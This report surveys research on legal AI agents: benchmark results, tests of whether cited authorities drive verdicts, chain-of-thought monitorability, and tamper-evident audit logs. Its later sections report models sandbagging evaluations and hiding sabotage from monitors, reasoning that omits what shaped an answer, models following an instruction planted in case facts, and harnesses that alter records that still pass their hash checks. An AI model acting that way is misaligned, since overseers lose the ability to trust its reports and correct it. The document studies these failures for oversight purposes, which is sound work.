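In one Chinese case from *DLawBench*, a client believed their employer had underpaid their year-end bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed a dependent version of this client for eight turns. It asked about the employment contract, the rules on performance pay, job changes, salary records and the links between two related companies.

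The model's memo covered 95% of the facts and scored 1.000 for fidelity, so the judges found no invented claims in it. The model had also asked three quarters of the listed questions, but it resolved only 10% of the facts and none of the issues.

The model treated the dispute as a claim for unpaid wages, as the client had. Its memo discussed time limits and how to preserve evidence, and presented a figure on the pay slip as strong proof of a debt. The model should first have checked whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and whether the amount depended on the client's job title. It should also have checked whether the later company was a separate employer, and whether the pay slip recorded a promise or just an accounting category. A correct memo would have warned the client that the claim would probably fail.

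An element table could easily have reproduced this mistake. Given a list of the elements of an unpaid wages claim, the agent could have filled the rows with accurate quotations from the client and real documents, and a supervisor checking each row against its source would have found nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would have had to question the choice of claim. This case was picked to illustrate a type of failure, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

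An explicit state might have helped more in another case. A withdrawn client complained that an online post about suspected abuse had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client avoided questions about whether the photograph was masked and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi K2.6 filled these gaps in the client's favour, treating the report as fabricated and the child as identifiable. It covered 0.818 of the facts but resolved none of the facts or issues. If a program had required a source for each fact before marking it as established, both points could have stayed open and the agent would have had a reason to ask again.

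### Better questions usually go with better answers

Despite these cases, the overall results of *DLawBench* suggest that a good process and good advice are related. Across the 26 models, the combined score for gathering information has a correlation of 0.94 with the combined score for legal reasoning (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), so models that do well at the first task nearly always do well at the second.

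Because a memo cannot resolve a fact that it does not cover, a small part of this correlation follows from the definitions. But the judges score the share of listed questions asked and the share of issues resolved from separate lists, and the two still correlate at about 0.93 in the published results. Without the top three and bottom three models, the correlation falls to about 0.73.

A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any single consultation. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the better models overall, but that did not help the client in the pay dispute. The correlation may exist because stronger models are better at everything, including asking questions and reasoning, in which case forcing a weak model to ask more questions might not improve its answers.

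*LexPilot* (Zhang et al., October 2026) provides more direct evidence because it varied the questions while keeping the model the same. Its experiment with relevant and irrelevant questions showed that models predict court decisions better after recovering the missing facts. So better answers do seem to come at least partly from gathering information.

### Complete facts and newer models

*LexPilot* also tests whether complete information is enough for correct advice. In the experiment on questions, the researchers accepted a dialogue as relevant only if it recovered every missing fact accurately. Models still did worse with these dialogues than with consultations that were complete from the start. Three of the newer models had the following scores for agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect.

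| Model | Missing facts recovered through questions | Complete consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.488 | 0.592 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in the dialogue and in how it presents the facts may explain part of the gap. The scores for complete consultations matter more here, because even when given every fact, the best of the ten tested models fell well short of perfect agreement. Not all of the shortfall is error, since some claims could reasonably have gone either way, but it is too large for missing facts to explain.

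Another test used clients who begin with incomplete or mistaken information and correct it in their next reply. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 with ordinary clients to 0.450 with these, and the other two models also did worse. This was a mild test because the clients corrected themselves without being asked. A client who never corrects a false story would probably lower scores further.

Knowing when to ask is a separate skill. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84 per cent of the incomplete consultations but also treated 39 per cent of the complete ones as incomplete. An unnecessary question usually harms a client less than premature advice, so it is better to err towards asking. The small legal model LegalOne-8B recognised gaps better than all five of the larger open models but was worse than most of them at asking useful questions. A developer who measured only whether an agent notices gaps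 could therefore choose the wrong model.

Automated judges scored these tests too. Two legal experts reviewed 300 of their decisions and agreed with 92.7 per cent. Agreement was highest, at 96 per cent, for identifying the predicted verdict, the simplest of the three judging tasks.

### Procedural regularity and the negligence standard

A good process cannot guarantee the right answer, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason other than accuracy to insist on one. The paper deals with computer systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to audit for tax or whether to grant a visa. One of its central ideas is procedural regularity, which, in the summary that The Living Library reproduces, means making decisions under announced rules and applying them consistently in each case.

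Procedural regularity protects people from arbitrary treatment. Suppose a legal aid office uses an agent to decide which workers get a free lawyer. If the agent demands payslips from Dana but not from someone with the same history, it has treated Dana unfairly, even if she would not have qualified. *Accountable Algorithms* argues that technical methods can show that a system meets such standards without fully disclosing its decision process. That would be useful in law, where files contain confidential information.

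Equal treatment matters less in private advice than when an office decides who gets help, because an adviser works for the client, who mainly needs advice that is right for her own case. An agent can also apply a bad rule consistently.

Negligence law is another reason to care about process. In countries such as England and the United States, wrong advice alone is not enough to make a lawyer liable. The client generally has to prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and that this caused a loss. A lawyer who asked Dana whether she had signed anything, and had no reason to doubt her answer, would probably not be liable for missing the resignation form she had forgotten.

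The standard makes sense because lawyers can control how carefully they work, but not what a client remembers or how a court will resolve an unsettled question. It also limits the effect of hindsight, which makes mistakes look more obvious than they were. But the result still matters, because a careless lawyer whose advice turns out to be right has usually caused no loss, and a client who missed a deadline because of bad advice often has to show that the original claim would have succeeded.

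For a legal AI agent, this standard would apply to the people who chose, designed and supervised it. A complete record could help them show that they had taken care, but it would not excuse a poor design. For example, a firm whose checklist omits agency work could hardly defend itself by proving that the agent followed the checklist.

### Judging an agent by its results alone

Another view is that people should judge an agent only by how often it is right, regardless of its process. The argument that doctors should use whatever works best on average applies to lawyers too, since clients want correct advice. In the JusticeAgent tests, GPT-5.6 without an element graph did better than a smaller model with one, so a client choosing between the two would have good reason to prefer the less structured system.

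The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* points out that people can verify an outcome by observing it, without understanding the model that produced it. But it still recommends procedural regularity and as much explanation as possible for highly consequential decisions. The outcome of legal advice is also often hard to observe, especially when wrong advice stops a client from filing a claim.

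Results also depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5 scores 88.56 per cent on Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking, which measures accuracy on set legal questions. On Artificial Analysis's test of legal work products, the same model scored 14.2 per cent, the highest score when the test launched. That test is based on tasks from the legal AI company Harvey and passes a piece of work only if it meets every criterion. If each task had 30 criteria and a model met each one 94 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 16 per cent of tasks. The 14.2 per cent score therefore does not mean that most of the work was wrong. But because a lawyer needs every essential part of a consultation to be right, the *LegalBench* score is not a reason to trust a whole consultation.

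The process of testing an agent's results also requires care. When Vals AI ran Harvey's benchmark, it found that the judge models could not properly assess contract edits unless the submitted files preserved tracked changes. Vals AI fixed the problem, which could otherwise have caused good work to be marked as bad.

If an agent was right in 950 of 1,000 realistic consultations and Dana's case resembles those in the test, she has good grounds to trust it in general. But she cannot tell from this result whether its advice to her is correct. A record of her consultation can show that the agent never asked about agency work, used an old statute or ignored her answer, but not that a resignation form was forgotten. A reader of the record will also miss a wrong legal rule unless they already know the right one or look it up.

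The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose a process check looks for unanswered questions and unverified sources, and flags 30 of the 50 wrong consultations and 95 of the 950 right ones. Then 24 per cent of flagged consultations are wrong (30 of 125), compared with about 2 per cent of unflagged ones (20 of 875). These numbers are invented, but they show how a lawyer could use a record to decide which advice to review first. To find the real numbers, researchers would have to run the check on consultations whose correct answers they already know.

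## Whether the stated reasoning determines the advice

A lawyer who reviews a flagged consultation will probably begin with the agent's stated reasons. Suppose the agent told Dana that she has a claim because a court has held that agency time counts towards the twelve months. The lawyer can check whether the decision exists and fits Dana's situation. But the agent might have given the same advice if the court had held the opposite, perhaps because most of the dismissal stories in its training data involved valid claims. In that case, the decision would support the advice without having influenced it, and the lawyer could not reliably use it to predict what the agent will tell the next client.

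Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model can accurately describe its bad reasoning, and it can give a sound legal argument for an answer it guessed.

### How to test a stated reason

The usual test changes a stated reason, keeps the facts the same and checks whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025), which describes a way of training models to be more faithful, expresses the result as a number:

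> faithfulness of a step = log p(answer, given the question and the original reasoning) − log p(answer, given the question and the reasoning with that step changed)

If changing the step about agency time lowers the probability of "Dana has a claim" from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores about 1.1 (using natural logarithms). If the probability falls only to 0.88, the step scores about 0.02, which means it makes almost no difference.

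This test cannot reveal influences that the model never mentions. To find those, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9 per cent.

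Legal consultations often include such hints. Dana might mention that her brother-in-law, who is a lawyer, thinks she has a strong claim. An agent could adopt his view and then justify it with a statute.

Young also used a keyword search and found that the models' reasoning text acknowledged hints about 87.5 per cent of the time, while their final answers did so only about 28.6 per cent of the time. A client usually sees only the final answer. The exact rates depend on how responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

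Both tests matter under the definition proposed in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It counts an explanation as faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and the steps include everything critical to the answer.

### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied the first kind of test to law. They used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including one that its developers had trained for legal reasoning. They instructed each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and end with a verdict. They then changed the authority, kept the facts the same, and ran the model again.

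They use "authority" loosely to mean whatever each task asks about. The table shows the main comparison for each dataset, with 30 cases per model. They tested the 70-billion-parameter model only on the first two tasks.

| Dataset | What the model decides | What the researchers changed | Cases in which the verdict changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECHR | Whether a state violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights | The article | 31.0–58.6% |
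| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five legal holdings fits an excerpt from a US decision | The name of the cited precedent, replaced with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of outputs, partly because they were instructed to name one. This rate therefore does not show how often models cite authorities unprompted.

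Sadhu and colleagues illustrate the method with a prisoner whose private medical letters the prison staff read without consent. In one run, the model must decide whether this violates Article 8, which protects private and family life. In the other, it must decide whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3 has changed its verdict when the article changed. If it found a violation both times, the choice of article would have made no difference to the result, even if each answer contained a fluent paragraph about the right article.

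### When an unchanged verdict is correct

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because two different rules can lead to the same result. If the prison staff had read nothing and treated the prisoner well, "no violation" would be right under both articles.

This problem makes the percentages in the table hard to interpret. In ContractNLI, the correct answers to the two questions differed in only 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40 per cent of the time. The tested models changed theirs slightly more often, in 43.3 to 50.0 per cent of cases. These scores look low, but they do not show that the models ignored the obligation.

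Sadhu and colleagues dealt with this by running a separate comparison on cases where the correct verdicts do differ. On these cases, a perfect model would score 100 per cent.

| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
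| Legal-Δ-14B | Not tested | Not tested | 66.7% |

The models kept the same verdict in a third to nearly four fifths of cases where the law required a different one. This is the study's best evidence that a named authority often does not determine the verdict.

Some of these failures may be ordinary legal mistakes, though. A model that considers each article carefully but judges it correctly only 80 per cent of the time would change its verdict in about 68 per cent of such cases, if its errors were independent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The best scores in the table are close to that figure, but most are well below it.

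The ContractNLI results also show that the authority had some influence. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in 8 of the 12 cases where it should have (67 per cent) and in 5 of the 18 where it should not have (28 per cent).

The CaseHOLD scores should be read differently, because replacing a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" does not change the correct holding. A careful reader would normally give the same answer. The low scores show that a model can give the same answer without the name of a case it cites, but, as the researchers acknowledge, this may be only because the rest of the excerpt contained enough information.

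The researchers also checked how often the verdicts changed for other reasons. On the human-rights task, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts. Any test of this kind needs such a baseline, because some verdicts will change no matter what the researcher edits.

Sadhu and colleagues then estimated each model's leaning from its internal activations at the end of every sentence, to find the point at which it settled on its verdict. On the human-rights task, no model settled before it had named the article. This does not establish that the article guided the decision, because the models usually repeated the article from the question in their opening sentence. The method took no reading before the end of that sentence, so it could have missed an earlier decision. The researchers hypothesize that models first name the authority as a formality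 and then decide mainly from the facts.

The samples are too small to rank the models reliably. Qwen3-14B's score of 31.0 per cent on the human-rights task, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13.8 to 48.3. The study also includes none of the leading commercial models, so current legal products may do better. In a separate test with an instruction planted in the case facts, the models usually gave the verdict it specified, though they would often have given that verdict without it.

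Since these models nearly always name the right authority when told to, its appearance in the answer is weak evidence that it affected the verdict. A lawyer who sees the correct decision on agency time in Dana's advice still does not know whether the agent would have advised her differently without it.

### Editing a checklist

An explicit state might do better than free text, because a person can change one row and know exactly what should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea outside law. Twelve open-weight models first filled in a structure, such as a checklist, and then gave an answer. In each task, a fixed rule determined the correct answer from the structure, so every edit to the structure had one correct result.

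In the grading task, for example, a model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the score is the sum of the weights of the true items. If a teacher changes one item from true to false, the score must fall by that item's weight.

The researchers edited the structures the models had filled in, correcting those that were wrong and introducing errors into those that were correct. They counted how often the answer followed from the model's own structure, and how often it followed from the structure both before and after the edit. The table gives averages over the twelve models and separate results for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

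| Task | Structure | Average, before edit | Average, before and after | Largest model, before edit | Largest model, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false rubric | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
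| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step values of variables | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

A model could therefore appear to follow its own checklist but fail to follow an edited one. This gap tended to be wide when the model could find the answer without the structure. On fact-checking, models answered 82 per cent of questions correctly without a checklist. In the programming task, a capable model can work out the output directly from the program, which may explain why the largest model so rarely followed an edited trace.

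A model can reasonably ignore an edit that inserts a false value into a program trace, because sticking to the program gives the right answer to the original question. Ignoring a correction is worse, and Somov and colleagues found that most models followed corrections less often than they followed introduced errors. The corrected cases may have been harder, since the models had already got them wrong. The finding still matters for legal work because a supervising lawyer would mostly make corrections.

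Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the structure as the most reliable source of information raised its score for following edits from 52 to 63 per cent on grading but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the grading score to 73 per cent. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent but did not make the model easier to correct, as its score for following edits was almost unchanged at 29 per cent.

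The most effective change was to let ordinary code calculate the answer. The model only had to pass the structure to a tool, which applied the rule. This reduced the gap to less than three percentage points in most combinations of model and task tested. Small models still made mistakes when copying a long rubric into the tool.

Even the largest of these models is far behind the current frontier, and the researchers switched off the Qwen 3 models' reasoning mode. None of the tasks was a legal consultation, where no fixed rule turns a completed table into good advice. But a legal agent can likewise bypass its table if Dana's whole conversation stays in the model's input.

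### Enforced state, state that the model reads, and later explanations

These results suggest that the format of the reasoning matters less than how the surrounding program uses that reasoning. Suppose a lawyer changes Dana's third row from "supported" to "open".

| Role of the row | Effect of the lawyer's change | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code uses the row to decide whether the agent may advise | The program blocks the advice | Read the code and test the block |
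| The model reads the row before it writes | The advice may or may not change | Run both versions many times and compare |
| The model writes the row after giving the advice | The advice stays the same | Change the facts and see whether the advice changes as the row implies |

A single system can combine these roles. In MAP-Law, code ends the search but the model chooses each action, and in L4L, a model writes up the solver's result. The faithfulness of one part doesn't guarantee the faithfulness of the other.

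Enforcement by code also applies only after someone or something has filled in the row, so it cannot show why the model accepted "about a year" as twelve months.

A developer can test the effect of a row that the model only reads by running Dana's consultation 20 times with "agency time counts" and 20 times with "agency time does not count". If the agent tells her she has a claim in 19 of the first 20 runs and 3 of the second 20, the row has a large effect on the advice. If it tells her so in 19 and 17, the row has little effect. A further 20 runs with the row reworded would show how much the advice varies by chance.

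Another option is to give the model that writes the advice only the table, not the chat. The model could then not use the chat to bypass a corrected row, but it would also lose any detail that nobody had entered in the table, such as Dana's agency months.

### Explanation or monitoring

The broader dispute concerns chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer. Barez and colleagues argue that this text is not enough to explain a model's decision. In one experiment they cite, researchers prompted models with example multiple-choice questions whose correct option always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate sum, but its explanation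 described adding the digits and carrying the one.

They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7 per cent of them, a central method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. The share was similar in law and finance (3 of 13 papers), but that sample is too small to say much about either field.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an overseer can use the stated reasoning for a different purpose, which is to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that this method will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend it alongside other safety methods.

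The two positions are closer than they may appear. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chain of thought for monitoring, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. The more important difference is between finding a problem in the reasoning and finding none. If an agent's reasoning contains the line "about a year, so twelve months is met", a lawyer has good reason to ask Dana for the exact date, even if that line did not produce the advice. But the lawyer cannot conclude from the absence of such a line that the agent handled Dana's service correctly.

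*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that current models are typically monitorable on tasks they cannot do without writing out their reasoning. If so, the written reasoning should be more informative for a long compensation calculation than for a familiar question that the model can answer immediately.

Faithful reasoning would not guarantee successful monitoring either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three AI judges to assess models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. They chose the right grade, out of three options, for 42 per cent of the main model's analyses. Grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across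 three models, the judges marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside text would cause a memory overflow. All three judges accepted this, although they had all the information they needed to see the error. Human experts rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. A plausible legal argument may likewise fail on one technical point that a general reader does not recognise.

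In a second study, Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. A monitor's success therefore does not prove that the reasoning text was useful. A fair test of a legal agent's reasoning would compare reviewers who see it with reviewers who see only the questions, searches and advice.

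### Measurements on models from 2026

Evidence about the newest models mostly concerns monitoring for dangerous behaviour, not legal advice, and the trend is unfavourable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' difficulty controlling their reasoning text as a safeguard, because it makes hiding anything from a monitor harder.

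Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. These results come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

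Other developers report similar difficulties. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) quote Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. They add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. On 2 December, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). They reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

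OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Even a future agent that isn't concealing anything might work out in a single step whether Dana's agency months count, and leave no text for a lawyer to check.

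Developers may be able to counter this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models directly for monitorability. However, a model trained this way may learn to score well on a measure without becoming easier to monitor. For that reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against training models on the scores from its measure.

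A law firm may not have the full text of an agent's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while one of Anthropic's settings returns the raw text. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove hesitation and changes of mind and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If an agent wavered over whether "about a year" was enough before accepting it, the summary might contain only the conclusion that Dana had twelve months' service.

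## What an audit record must contain and who may read it

Since an agent's stated reasoning may be incomplete, a reviewer also needs an audit record of what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for such a record. It starts from the verdict an auditor wants to reach after something has gone wrong, which covers what the agent did and in what context, whether the action complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition, so a record that fails any of the five leaves the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy.

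### The five conditions applied to Dana's advice

Suppose an agent tells Dana she probably has a claim because agency time counts, and a supervising lawyer approves the advice. The claim fails, and a second lawyer wants to know why.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the record of Dana's advice needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Each question, search and citation, with the exact query and the text that came back |
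| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Failed searches, blocked drafts, retries and the approval |
| Checkable policies | Did the agent comply? | Every field that the firm's rules depend on |
| Attributed responsibility | Who was responsible? | The chain from Dana's request, through the agent and its tools, to the lawyer who approved the advice |
| Protected evidence | Is the record trustworthy? | A way to detect later changes |

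A log can mention every action but give too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and its fidelity, the share of necessary fields recorded for each action. Suppose the log lists all ten of the agent's searches but records only the time of each, while a reviewer needs the time, database, query and results. The log covers 100 per cent of the actions with 25 per cent fidelity. The second lawyer can see that the agent searched at 10:02, but not whether it searched for agency work.

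An audit record should cover the whole run because the same final action can have different histories. Suppose the program blocked the first draft of Dana's advice because the row on service was still open. The model then changed the row to "supported" without new evidence, and the second draft passed. A log of only the successful steps would make this look like a routine consultation. Sterling's design avoids this by recording every proposal that the central program rejects, along with the rule it would have broken.

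Responsibility is harder to record. A firm's intake agent might pass Dana's question to a research agent, which then calls a vendor's database. If the log names only the research agent, nobody can tell who gave it the question or whether the instructions left out the agency months. The tool that Nian and colleagues tested records which component carried out an action, but only part of the chain that led to it.

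They leave each organisation to decide how complete its record must be, and give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. They also have not yet fully audited any system using all five conditions.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The condition on checkable policies covers rules that a program can check. Such a check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record does not contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues call the last result undecidable.

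Take the rule "cite a provision only after checking the version in force", and suppose the agent's log contains these invented entries.

| Time | Action | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | Retrieve provision | Section 12, length of service |
| 10:03 | Check version | Completed |
| 10:04 | Cite provision in advice | Section 12 |

The log has no field for the version date. Suppose the legislature raised the service threshold from twelve months to two years last spring, before Dana's dismissal. The agent may have checked the new version or the old one, and the log would contain the same three lines either way. A checking program can safely return only "undecidable", because "complied" would be wrong if the agent used the old version and "broke the rule" would be wrong if it used the new one.

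Nian and colleagues state the general result formally. In words, it is:

A rule is undecidable from the record if it requires a field that is missing from every entry that could help decide the rule.

By their definition, a rule is decidable only if the relevant entries together contain every field it requires. If a field is missing from all of them, adding more entries in the same format does not make the rule decidable. A firm could log ten thousand consultations without the version date, and the version rule would be undecidable for every one. If two of a firm's five rules need that date, only 60 per cent of its rules are decidable, however long the log becomes.

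The result is slightly too strong if "requires" means every field that the rule mentions. If a complete log showed that the agent cited section 12 without checking any version, the agent would have broken the rule, and the missing date would not matter. A reviewer can also sometimes recover a missing field from other content. If the log had kept the retrieved text, the reviewer could tell from the words "twelve months" that the agent used the old version.

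A firm should therefore write its rules first and work out the log's fields from them. For the version rule, the log must record the provision, the version and its dates, the date that matters for the client's case, and the time of the check. De Martim's date-based lookup would supply most of these. No list of fields would be enough to show whether an agent followed a rule such as "ask everything a careful lawyer would ask", because checking that requires legal judgement.

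### From an editable log to a signed one

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels:

- **Level 0, no protection:** someone with access can change an entry without detection, as in an ordinary database table.
- **Level 1, append-only:** the system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Nothing cryptographic links the entries.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it.
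- **Level 3, signed:** a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short string that a program computes from a text. Any change to the text produces a different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash of each entry also depends on the previous hash:

> hash of entry 4 = H(content of entry 4, hash of entry 3)

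If someone changes Dana's service in entry 3 from eleven months to fourteen, the hash of entry 3 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash. An outside party can detect this by keeping a copy of a recent hash, known as a checkpoint. Signatures help only if the person altering the log does not hold the signing key, since a firm with its own key could rewrite the log and sign it again. If the firm first signs the log after Dana complains, the signature also cannot show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

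This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a tool that some of them built, which intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It checks each call against rules and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. This includes the time to extract the call's text, send it to the checking service and back, classify it and apply the rules. At the median rate, fifty intercepted calls in Dana's consultation would add less than half a second in total, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

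Creating the hash chain probably accounts for very little of the 8.3 milliseconds. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a different system, writing one hash-chained entry took 0.73 microseconds, less than a ten-thousandth of that time. Human review causes longer delays, because Aegis can hold a call until a reviewer decides. Aegis also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent), and each may take up a lawyer's time. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen these results.

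### What a silent record proves

Protecting a log against changes does not help with events that never entered it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao first turns this into a claim that records can settle: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had already approved the recipient and the attachment. The evidence comes from the agent's own log, a server that stores approvals, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. Zhao then considers what different evidence would prove:

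- The agent's settings include an approval step. This does not settle the claim, because settings do not record which emails the agent sent.
- All three records agree about one email. That email complied, but the firm still has to match every other email sent in March.
- A user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, and the email went out, but the approval server holds no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the claim for the whole month.
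- The firm has lost the server's log for the hour of another email. No approval appears in the surviving records, but one may have existed, so the result for this email is undecidable.
- The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every integrity check, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account.

A missing entry is therefore evidence that something didn't happen only if the record would have contained it. If Dana's log has no question about agency work, her second lawyer can conclude that the agent never asked only after confirming that the log captures every message. Dana's own copy of the chat might settle the point.

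A claim about every case is also easier to disprove than to support. A single unapproved piece of advice disproves "a lawyer approves all advice", while supporting the claim requires evidence about every piece. Zhao proves that a log written only by the firm and its agent cannot support such a claim, because they could leave out a violation and the remaining entries would look the same as if it had never happened. Even a genuine approval does not show what the lawyer understood. Zhao constructed the email case for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent.

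Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that missing entries are a practical problem. In all 16 agent-building frameworks they examined, the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, was the only writer of the record. They then made one harness leave the model's reply out of 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others. Its hash chain verified all 28, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false records. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

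Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and mixed these with the originals. The best AI reader detected 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals, while a panel of human readers detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent. Comparing records with a second log kept outside the harness worked much better. In one test, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The agents were doing programming tasks, so the exact rates may differ for legal work, but the comparison does not depend on the subject.

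For a legal agent, the second log could come from the model provider, the legal database, or the service that delivers messages to clients. Each would then hold part of Dana's confidential consultation.

### Whether an opponent can demand the record

A record that helps Dana's second lawyer would also help her employer. An explicit consultation state may be more damaging than an ordinary chat because it lists in one place the weak points of her case, such as the missing payslips and the lack of proof that she had no hearing.

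In the United States, attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine might apply. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and the doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the employer could still ask Dana under oath when she started work.

The first ruling on this question in a criminal investigation went against the user. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do so. Federal agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him. Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, for three reasons:

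- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties.
- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. Rakoff considered this a closer question.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had not prepared the documents at his lawyers' request and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over any information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude.

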